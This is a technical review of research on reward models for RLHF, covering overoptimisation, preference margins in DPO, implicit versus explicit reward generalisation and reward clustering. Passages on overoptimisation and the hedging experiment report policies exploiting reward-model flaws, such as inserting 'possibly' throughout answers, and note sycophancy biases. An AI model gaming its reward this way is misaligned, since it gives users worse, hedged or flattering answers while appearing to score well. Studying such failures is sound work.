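*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses meta-learning. The method trains a policy on the reward model's scores, checks whether that policy gives preferred responses a higher probability, and adjusts the reward model accordingly. This tests the reward model by the policy it produces rather than by the spread of its scores, but it requires stronger supervision, in the form of labelled preferences from several distributions.

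### Retraining without new labels

Later researchers also looked for ways to get more from the original labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to labelled pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce:

weight = [current probability of chosen × current probability of rejected] / [original probability of chosen × original probability of rejected]

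If the policy has become twice as likely to write the chosen response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 6. With unlimited data, weighting pairs this way gives the same average loss as collecting labels on the current policy's responses. With limited data, a few pairs can dominate the loss, so the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, which leaves the pairs almost equally weighted.

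They tested the method on summarisation, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a larger reward model as the judge. Over three runs, the average win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary PPO, 71.4% with two stages of training and 73.6% with three.

Much of this gain may not come from the reward model. The method also resets the KL penalty at each stage, so the policy is penalised for drifting from its latest version rather than from the original. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. MetaRM's gains over ordinary PPO might have a similar explanation, since Wang and colleagues mention a "dynamic KL penalty term" in their repeated rounds.

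Another approach labels new responses automatically. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) adds synthetic preferences between the policy's own samples to the human data. In Ackermann and colleagues' reimplementation, this method had a win rate of 57.1% on summaries, lower than ordinary PPO's, although results varied widely between runs.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows how such labels can go wrong. A simple method treats the highest-scoring response in a group as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In one case, these were two equally correct answers, "Color motion-picture photography" (7.719) and "Color cinematography" (7.469). The paper's method, SAVE, compares each score with a reference value, here 5.375, and so treats both answers as positive. But SAVE still sorts responses by the reward model's scores, so a wrong answer that the model scores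 too highly could also be treated as positive.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model so the scores can adapt as the policy changes.

### Retraining with new labels

New labels can correct errors that cannot be detected from the original pairs. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the latest policy's responses in place of people. True quality improved from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

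Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was most reliable. When training continued from an overoptimised policy, a better reward model often failed to repair it. This suggests the reward model has to be updated before the policy becomes badly overoptimised.

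In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model after every batch of 64 new labels. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. A set of 100 small scoring networks predicts which response would win in each possible pair, and the method requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most.

In one example, the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." MetaRM's difference loss would favour separating the scores within each pair. Asghari and colleagues avoid labelling the first pair, whose responses mean the same thing, and let the labeller decide the order of the second.

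The paper's policy, trained with fewer than 20,000 labels, matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected before reinforcement learning began. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and judged the results, so the reduction in labels could differ with human annotators. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

Reliable labels are easier to get for some tasks. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and reward model together on questions with known answers. A rule picks out a correct response from the policy, and another language model writes an incorrect one to pair with it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a different method, also called MetaRM, that scores written critiques and uses human feedback to update its scoring model before each policy update.

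A reward model doesn't always need retraining when the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct stayed accurate on 25,600 responses from a changing policy. Its estimates differed from the actual success rates by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same model. Its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

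## Margins from comparing one preference with another

People who find it hard to rate the strength of a preference may still be able to say which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to set margins. The gap between the scores of the two responses in the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. The experiments train policies directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. One version of the method ranked held-out pairs much more accurately, while another produced better responses.

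### How one preference sets the margin for another

Each label compares two preference pairs, which can come from different prompts. In an example from the labelling model's instructions, one prompt asks for a short poem about dogs. The chosen poem is about a dog and the rejected one is about a cat. Another prompt asks whether a dog or a cat has two hands. The chosen answer explains that both have four paws, and the rejected one calls the question invalid. The preference between the poems is stronger because the rejected poem is on the wrong subject, while both answers about hands are acceptable.

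Ratings have only a few levels, and annotators who agree on the better response may use those levels differently. Studies of other labelling tasks have found comparisons more reliable than ratings. Chittepu and colleagues cite these studies as motivation, but they did not test human annotators. An annotator would have to read two prompts and four responses for each label.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, score gaps from different prompts are comparable even though the scores themselves are not. The method therefore avoids a problem with APLOT, whose margins depend on comparing scores across prompts.

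The loss is

loss = −log σ(gap of stronger preference − m)

where m is the current gap of the weaker preference, limited to the range from 0 to 10. Suppose the stronger preference has a gap of 1 and the weaker one a gap of 2. Then m is 2, the loss is 1.31, and the push to widen the stronger preference's gap is 0.73 instead of the usual 0.27.

Training could also lower this loss by narrowing the weaker preference's gap, and might even put that pair in the wrong order. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating m as a constant when the gradient is calculated, so each comparison trains the model only on the stronger preference.

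Most preferences are the stronger in some comparisons and the weaker in others, so widening the gap for one preference raises the margins for others. Chittepu and colleagues found that without limits on the margin, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. They therefore clip m and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model. The table shows the effect of clipping when the stronger preference has a gap of 1.

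| Gap of weaker preference | Margin after clipping | Push without clipping | Push with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lower limit matters when the model ranks the weaker pair in the wrong order. A margin of −3 would remove nearly all the push on the stronger pair, so the limit raises the margin to 0, which gives the ordinary loss. The upper limit makes no difference to the push at a gap of 1, but it makes the push fall to 0.5 at a gap of 10 instead of 30.

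### Direct preference optimisation and its implicit reward

The experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which gives response y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

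where π_ref is the reference model, r(y) is the score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the score gap. The remaining term, β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], is called the implicit reward. DPO puts the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy to minimise the loss.

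In DPO with β = 0.1, the value used by Chittepu and colleagues, doubling the chosen response's probability and halving the rejected one's gives a reward gap of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. For a gap of 1, training has to multiply the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A margin in DPO therefore changes the policy directly, whereas a margin in a separate reward model changes only the scores used in a later stage of training.

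Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can represent essentially any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. In principle, an implicit reward model can therefore rank responses exactly as a separate, or explicit, reward model does, but the two may learn different things from the same limited data.

### Two ways of choosing the comparisons

Chittepu and colleagues used the ratings in UltraFeedback to decide which of two preferences was stronger, then discarded the ratings. They made 120,000 comparisons, about two for each preference pair, in two ways:

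- Iterative sampling compares each preference with two weaker ones.
- Random sampling draws two preferences at random and labels the stronger one.

Iterative sampling includes many more comparisons between weak preferences than random sampling does. If it picks the weaker ones at random, both preferences come from the weakest quarter of the dataset in 25% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random sampling.

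The methods also differ in how often they train the model on each pair, because only the stronger preference in a comparison contributes to the gradient. Iterative sampling uses every pair equally often. Random sampling uses the strongest pairs about four times each and the weakest hardly at all, much as the scaled loss gives extra weight to strong preferences.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six runs. Test accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The win rate compares a policy's responses with those from ordinary DPO, as judged by UltraRM, a larger reward model. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate is corrected for length.

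| Method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.15% | 75.46 | – | 11.74% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.18% | 75.78 | 54.9% | 11.74% |
| Margin from ratings | 71.85% | 77.45 | 61.3% | 12.40% |
| Scaled loss | 72.05% | 77.13 | 53.7% | 10.99% |
| Comparisons, iterative sampling | 79.97% | 76.73 | 57.8% | 12.30% |
| Comparisons, random sampling | 71.09% | 78.87 | 62.4% | 14.24% |

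Iterative sampling raised test accuracy by nearly nine points, but random sampling produced better responses on both measures. Random sampling only narrowly beat the margin from ratings on UltraRM's win rate, 62.4% to 61.3%, with an uncertainty of about 1.1 points on each figure. Even so, the comparisons were at least as useful as the ratings they came from.

Iterative sampling improved accuracy on weak preferences but reduced it somewhat on strong ones. Its implicit gaps also reflected the strength of preferences less well. Their linear correlation with the pairs' differences in ratings was 0.24, compared with 0.29 for ordinary DPO and 0.36 for random sampling.

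On RewardBench, iterative sampling scored 87.7 on chat, 12 points above ordinary DPO, but 69.8 on reasoning, 6 points below it. Iterative and random sampling both raised the safety score by about 10 points. They also lowered the score on hard chat questions from 64.5, to 59.6 with iterative sampling and to 62.5 with random sampling. Llama 2's large margin had also reduced accuracy on the most similar responses.

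The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Iterative sampling had a test accuracy of 82%, compared with 69% for ordinary DPO and 71% for random sampling, but its win rate was 56%, lower than random sampling's 63%. UltraRM may favour policies that fit UltraFeedback, because it was trained on that dataset. When the researchers instead used a Skywork reward model to judge the 3B policies, random sampling still had the highest win rate, at 64.3%, followed by the margin from ratings at 62.8%.

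### Labels from GPT-4.1 and the effect of longer training

To test labels that did not come from ratings, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to compare randomly paired preferences from a sample of 5,000. They discarded the 7.9% of comparisons that it labelled as ties. Its labels matched the order given by the ratings in 75.4% of the remaining comparisons. They tested only random sampling, because iterative sampling requires searching for weaker preferences to compare with each one.

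| Method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62.84% | 73.05 | – | 7.66% |
| Margin from ratings | 61.33% | 73.77 | 56.9% | 10.40% |
| Scaled loss | 64.02% | 73.51 | 50.7% | 8.09% |
| Comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1 | 62.98% | 73.57 | 62.2% | 11.07% |

Using the comparisons hardly changed accuracy, but it gave a win rate 5.3 points higher than using the margin from ratings. On AlpacaEval, the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

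Some of the higher win rate may come from longer training, because the method uses two comparisons per preference and so takes about twice as many training steps as the baselines. Chittepu and colleagues checked this on the full dataset by training the baselines for a second epoch. Accuracy fell for all the baselines, and their best win rate was 59.5%, below the 62.4% for random sampling. The researchers report no such check for smaller datasets.

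An experiment with 7,500 preferences suggests that the number of steps matters there. Each cell gives test accuracy, then win rate.

| Comparisons per preference | Iterative sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% / 55% | 67% / 57% |
| 2 | 67% / 68% | 66% / 71% |
| 4 | 65% / 77% | 66% / 77% |
| 8 | 64% / 75% | 65% / 77% |
| 16 | 63% / 69% | 66% / 72% |

On the same data, the margin from ratings had a win rate of 60%. With one comparison per preference, which takes the same number of steps, both sampling methods did worse. The paper reports a 17-point advantage over the margin from ratings when data are scarce, but the 77% result took at least four times as many steps as the 60% result. Without longer runs of the baselines, it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from the labels.

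The two sampling methods gave similar results in this experiment, so the trade-off between them does not always appear. But accuracy and output quality still diverged with longer training. When iterative sampling used four comparisons per preference instead of one, its win rate rose by 22 points and its accuracy fell by 2 points.

### Explaining the trade-off

Chittepu and colleagues suggest that iterative sampling overfits to weak preferences, which are often noisy. This would help on UltraFeedback's test pairs, which resemble the training data, and do harm elsewhere. They support the idea with a bound for a linear reward model trained on n pairs with fixed margins mᵢ:

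chance of misranking a new pair ≤ (average margin loss) / log 2 + (constant / n) × √(sum of 1/mᵢ²) + allowance for chance

Small margins make the middle term large. With four margins of 1, the square root is 2, and changing one margin to 0.1 raises it to 10.1. Iterative sampling produces more small margins, so its bound is weaker.

The researchers acknowledge that their method does not meet the bound's assumptions. Its margins change during training, the comparisons reuse the same pairs, and clipping allows margins of zero, which would make the middle term infinite. Another problem, which they do not mention, is that the bound applies only to new pairs from the training distribution, where iterative sampling was more accurate.

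Chittepu and colleagues also ran a test in which they reversed each label with a probability of 50%, so that the labels contained no information about which preference was stronger. Test accuracy rose slightly with iterative sampling and fell slightly with random sampling, while win rates fell with both. The researchers conclude that iterative sampling's gain in accuracy may come mainly from its many comparisons between weak preferences, not from the labels.

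Random labels also change which pairs the model learns from. Under iterative sampling, they make the weaker preference in each comparison count as the stronger one half the time, so weak pairs get more training than before. But how often the model trains on weak pairs can't fully explain the gain, because iterative sampling with correct labels uses every pair equally often, as ordinary DPO does, and ordinary DPO reached only 71.15%. The cause of the gain remains unclear.

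Another test made errors more likely when two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise setting, preferences whose strengths differed by 2 points would get the right label only 53% of the time. Yet from the lowest to the highest setting, iterative sampling's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3%, and random sampling's win rate rose from 56% to 59%. The researchers describe this as robustness to noise. The result also conflicts with the fall in win rates in the first test, making it harder to tell how much the labels contribute to output quality.

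Accuracy and output quality can also differ for the simpler reason that test accuracy depends on how training changes the probabilities of existing responses, most of which the policy would almost never write. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but could not generate a single correct route.

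They also prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). Correct responses can therefore stay rare if they are rare enough at the start.

### Whether the results apply to explicit reward models

The loss can also train an explicit reward model. Chittepu and colleagues give the formula for this but did not test it. The results may not hold for explicit reward models, because these generalise differently from implicit ones.

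*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same preference data. The two types were similarly accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On other datasets, the implicit models were less accurate, by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

Razin and colleagues attribute this weakness to a greater reliance on particular words. Suppose the hidden states are fixed and training updates only the explicit model's output layer. One training step on a preference pair then changes the score of a new response by

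step size × σ(−gap) × [h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))]

where h is a response's hidden state. A new response gains if its hidden state resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's, even if it uses different words. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each word. Making "yes" more likely at one point in a response makes alternatives such as "absolutely" less likely there, although they mean much the same.

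To test this, the researchers trained both types to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over responses that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely", explicit models remained 100% accurate, while implicit models dropped to about 2%.

The researchers then trained reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To make score gaps comparable, they divided each gap by the standard deviation of the model's scores.

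| Test data | Explicit: accuracy | Implicit: accuracy | Explicit: average gap | Implicit: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The explicit models had wider gaps on all three kinds of data and were more accurate on the first two, but the implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code. This differs from the results of Lin and colleagues, whose unfamiliar datasets were mostly conversations, questions and summaries. Implicit models are therefore not worse on every kind of unfamiliar data, and reliance on particular words cannot be the only difference between the two types.

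Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap in accuracy between implicit and explicit models. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence against the idea that implicit models rank responses poorly because they must also learn to generate good ones. The gap also remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they let explicit models use the hidden states of every word in the response.

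These differences make it hard to predict how comparing one preference with another would affect an explicit reward model. Iterative sampling might have raised accuracy by helping DPO learn word patterns that recur in UltraFeedback. If so, an explicit model might gain less, but nobody has tested this.

Random sampling may not lead to better responses in other setups either. In DPO, a wider gap moves the policy further from the reference model, much as a smaller β would. All the main comparisons used β = 0.1, so they do not show whether a smaller β would have worked as well. With an explicit reward model, GRPO can cancel much of the effect of wider gaps.

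Existing results suggest that the best way to use preference strength depends on the type of model and the length of training. Nvidia's researchers found that the scaled loss beat the margin loss for explicit reward models, but the two performed about equally in DPO. Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO with a margin from ratings had a higher win rate than the scaled loss after one epoch (61.3% to 53.7%) but a lower one after two (56.1% to 59.5%).

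The trade-off between accuracy and output quality may also be weaker when a reward model labels new responses instead of serving as the policy itself. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels fresh responses from the policy and DPO trains the policy on those labels. The starting policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.09% on AlpacaEval. After two rounds, the win rate rose to 13.86% with labels from an explicit reward model, the type that generalised better, and to 11.13% with labels from an implicit one.

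## Reward models that separate equally good responses

Margins, weights and comparisons between preferences are all meant to give better responses clearly higher scores. But many prompts have several equally good answers, and a score gap between two of them pushes the policy to change for reasons unrelated to quality. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. They found it in four popular reward models and reduced it by merging similar scores, although this also made good responses harder to tell from bad ones.

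### Correct answers with different scores

One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament has singles and doubles champions, so several names are equally correct. The table shows how two public reward models score seven of the example's eight answers.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
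| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Skywork V1 scores Djokovic 18 points above Farah, although both answers are correct. Even its scores for Strýcová and Hsieh, who won the same title together, differ by 6.5 points.

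Viswanathan and colleagues measure such errors with a tolerance ε, and count any gap of ε or less as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(score of better response > score of worse response + ε)

specificity = P(|score gap| ≤ ε, given that the two responses are equally good)

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. Raising ε increases specificity but lowers discriminative ability. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have 100% specificity and 0% discriminative ability.

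For the seven answers above, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 80% at ε = 3, because it scores the correct answer more than 3 points higher in eight of the ten pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. Its specificity is 9%, because only one of the 11 pairs of equally good answers, Djokovic and Strýcová, has scores within 3 points of each other. For all eight answers, the paper's figures are 83.3% and 25%. The 25% is possible only if the 3.1-point gap between the two wrong answers counts as a tie. For ArmoRM, at ε = 0.008, the figures are 58.3% and 18.7%.

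Accuracy combines the two measures when it includes equally good pairs:

accuracy = discriminative ability × share of unequal pairs + specificity × share of equal pairs

Both measures here use ε = 0. Skywork V1 orders nine of the ten unequal pairs correctly but never gives two answers exactly the same score, so its accuracy over all 21 pairs is 43%. Its accuracy is 90% on the unequal pairs alone, which are the only kind most benchmarks use.

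### The limits of a tolerance

A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still be highly oversensitive. To show this, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality comes in whole-number levels and that

score = s × quality + constant + noise

where s is the spacing between levels. The noise is unrelated to quality, but it is not random from one reading to the next. It might reflect a response's style, for example, so a policy can learn to exploit it.

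Suppose the noise is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. In units of s, levels are 1 apart and the noise runs from −½ to ½. Scores from different levels never overlap, so their order is always right. The difference d between the noise in two responses lies between −1 and 1 and is most often near 0. For t between 0 and 1, the probability that d exceeds t is (1 − t)²/2.

For responses one level apart, the gap is 1 + d. It fails to exceed ε when d is at or below −(1 − ε), which has a probability of ε²/2. For equally good responses, the gap is d, and it exceeds ε in one direction or the other with a probability of (1 − ε)². Therefore

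discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε)

average of the two = ½ + ε − ¾ε²

The slope of the average is 1 − 3ε/2, which is zero at ε = 2/3.

| ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

No tolerance takes the average above 5/6, or 83.3%. Suppose bad responses score between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Two good responses can score 0.51 and 1.49, a gap of 0.98, while a bad response can score 0.49, only 0.02 below the weaker good one. No rule based only on the size of the gap can judge both pairs correctly.

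A threshold at 0.5 can bring both measures to 100% at any tolerance below 1, because it uses the position of the scores. Every score above 0.5 becomes 1 and every other score becomes 0. But the threshold has to be in the right place. At 0.4, 10% of bad responses would count as good, so discriminative ability would fall to 90%, and 18% of pairs of bad responses would get different scores.

When the noise follows a normal distribution, scores from different levels overlap, and even the best threshold makes mistakes. If the levels are two standard deviations apart, the raw scores order 92% of unequal pairs correctly. A threshold halfway between the levels orders only 71% of unequal pairs correctly, but it gives 73% of equally good pairs the same score. These two measures average 72%, while the raw scores average at most 68% at any tolerance. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midpoint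 threshold always has the higher average in this setting, but their result assumes that losing a real distinction is as bad as making a false one.

### Reward clustering

In practice, nobody knows where the thresholds lie. The ordinal method of Afsharrad and colleagues learns them from ratings while training the reward model. Reward clustering, the method proposed by Viswanathan and colleagues, instead works on a finished reward model and needs no ratings. For each prompt, it processes a group of responses in five steps:

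1. Score each response in the ordinary way.
2. Score it four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the reward model's internal values each time. The spread of these scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
3. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their true scores are within a distance Δ of each other. The calculation assumes that each score has a normally distributed error with the spread found in step 2.
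4. Group the responses so that this probability is above a cut-off, p*, for every pair within a group.
5. Rank the groups by average score and give all the responses in a group the same whole-number reward.

The researchers set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8 for Skywork V1. Suppose that each of its seven Wimbledon scores has a standard deviation of 2, an invented figure. Two answers can then share a group if their scores differ by less than about 7.6. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh form the upper group, while Cabal and Farah are in the lower group with the two wrong answers.

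Specificity rises from 9% to 45%, but discriminative ability drops from 80% to 60%. Clustering removes the false differences among the first three champions, but it cannot correct Skywork's low scores for the other two, and it erases Cabal's small lead over the wrong answers. Whole-number rewards also discard the distances between groups, so a group that is barely better than the next gets the same extra reward as one that is far better.

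Using 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout runs made almost no difference, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. If the estimated errors are small compared with Δ, the method just groups scores that lie within Δ of one another, which would not require dropout. The baselines did not include this simpler version. Clustering increased training time by about 15%.

### The "Ties" test

RewardBench 2 includes 102 prompts designed for this problem, which Malik and colleagues wrote by hand with some help from AI models. One prompt, "Name a color of the rainbow", has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. These prompts form one of six equally weighted parts of the benchmark, so they make up a sixth of the overall score. Viswanathan and colleagues incorrectly give the share as a sixteenth.

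The benchmark's score for this set is weighted 60% on accuracy and 40% on margin. Accuracy requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. The margin part requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Malik and colleagues want a reward model to favour correct answers over wrong ones more strongly than it favours one correct answer over another.

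A reward model can get a perfect score while still scoring some correct answers much higher than others. If the correct answers score between 5 and 9 and the best wrong answer scores 0.5, the gap of 4.5 between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread of 4 among the correct ones. A policy that already answers correctly would still learn to prefer the answer that scores 9.

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore applied their own measures to the same prompts. They put the scores for each prompt on a common scale and set ε to 0.10, about a tenth of the spread. The table shows each result before and after clustering.

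| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Clustering raised the average for all four reward models. GRM gained the most, as its specificity rose by 37 points while its discriminative ability fell by 14. Averaging four dropout scores without grouping them did not help, so the gains come from the grouping.

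The benchmark's own score fell for all four models. The margin part rose for three of them, but the accuracy part fell sharply, from 83.3 to 35.3 for GRM and from 99.0 to 74.5 for Skywork V1. A model fails the whole prompt if even one wrong answer is in the same group as a correct one. This standard is strict, but the errors are real, because a policy learns nothing from a correct and a wrong answer that get the same reward.

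The specificity figures also depend on treating all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad. A reward model that scored "pink" above "Tuesday" as a colour of the rainbow would get a lower specificity figure, even though many people would find that distinction reasonable.

### The hedging experiment

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether oversensitivity harms a policy by building reward models with a known false preference. They sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts with precise instructions, then sorted the responses by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

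Most of the preference pairs had a correct response and an incorrect one in the same tone. The others had a hedged response and a confident one that were both correct or both incorrect, with the hedged one labelled as chosen. These false preferences made up 10% of the pairs in one dataset and 20% in another.

The Bradley–Terry loss widens the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses even when they are equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* points out that when two equivalent answers are labelled chosen and rejected, the reward model can separate them only by surface features such as phrasing. A fixed margin term can make this worse by widening the gap further. Margins based on ratings, as in Llama 2, avoid the problem only if annotators recognise such pairs as nearly equal.

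Policies trained on the raw scores first improved at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% false preferences, they used more and more hedging words. One policy answered a riddle at step 32 with "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112, it was adding "possibly" throughout the answer. With clustered rewards, the policy hedged less and its answer to the riddle stopped changing after step 64. In runs with three random seeds, hedging still increased somewhat with clustering, but performance on the instructions did not fall.

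Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of preferences were false but failed badly when 20% were. Because clipping limits only extreme scores, it may remove score differences that reflect correctness while leaving the smaller rewards for hedging in place.

The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a preference present in a small share of the data, but the researchers chose a feature unusually easy to learn. Real reward models have comparable faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, as well as preferences for the styles of particular language models and for the order of answers.

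### Training with real reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using each of the four public reward models with and without clustering. Half of the 60,000 prompts involved mathematics or precise instructions, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers used two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds, and tested the policies on IFEval for following instructions and on GSM8K and MATH for mathematics.

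This gave 24 comparisons. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in ten of them, and the other 14 differences were within one standard deviation. Chance alone should have produced some clear losses as well as wins, so this is evidence for clustering. It is weaker evidence than 24 independent experiments would give, because each policy was evaluated on all three tests.

The results on MATH show how much detail the averages can leave out. Each cell gives the score with raw rewards, then with clustered rewards. The policy scored 47.2 before training.

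| Reward model | Weak KL penalty | Strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The largest gains came with ArmoRM, where training on raw rewards had badly damaged the policy. Clustering reversed much of the damage, but both ArmoRM policies still ended below their starting point. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, clustering lowered the average by 18 points. This counts as within the noise because one of the three runs collapsed, giving a standard deviation of 28. In that run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, a failure that also occurred with raw rewards.

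All the policies started from the same model and were trained with GRPO, which may make clustering look more useful than it would with other algorithms. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges small gaps between equally good responses. In image generation, where reward models give similar images nearly identical scores, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage" that the policy learns to exploit. If clustering puts all the responses to a prompt in one group, GRPO makes no update for that prompt apart from the KL penalty. An algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would give small differences little weight even without clustering.

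### Which reward variance helps

Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance can slow training. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance is useful between responses of different quality but harmful between equally good ones.

For any prompt, the total can be split into these two parts:

reward variance = variance between quality levels + average variance within a level

In the earlier case with evenly spread noise and two quality levels, if half of the policy's responses are good, the variance between levels is 0.25 and the variance within them is 0.083. A quarter of the total variance therefore comes from differences unrelated to quality. A correct threshold removes that quarter, reducing the total from 0.333 to 0.25. Because GRPO then divides by a smaller standard deviation, its average push on a good response rises from 0.87 to 1, so the reward model with lower variance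 trains the policy better in this case.

If reward variance within a quality level is unrelated to quality, its effects on average quality initially cancel out. Quality falls later, when the policy has learned the feature that causes this variance and overuses it, as with hedging. Variance between levels helps only if the better responses score higher.

This reply qualifies the case for high variance without contradicting Razin and colleagues' theorem. It also fits their results for RM-Gemma-2B, which had high variance but was not the best reward model for training a policy. However, Viswanathan and colleagues do not report the two parts of the variance separately in their policy experiments, so those experiments do not test the explanation directly.

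Merging scores is also harmful if it removes real differences between responses. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions, provides some evidence on how often tied responses differ in quality. The share of groups in which every response had the same reward rose from 2.8% in the first epoch to 7.7% in the third, and most of the later ties were at the maximum reward. A separate judge compared responses within 847 tied groups and found an acceptable preference in only 90 (10.6%). Most of the tied responses were therefore either about equally good or too close for that judge to separate.

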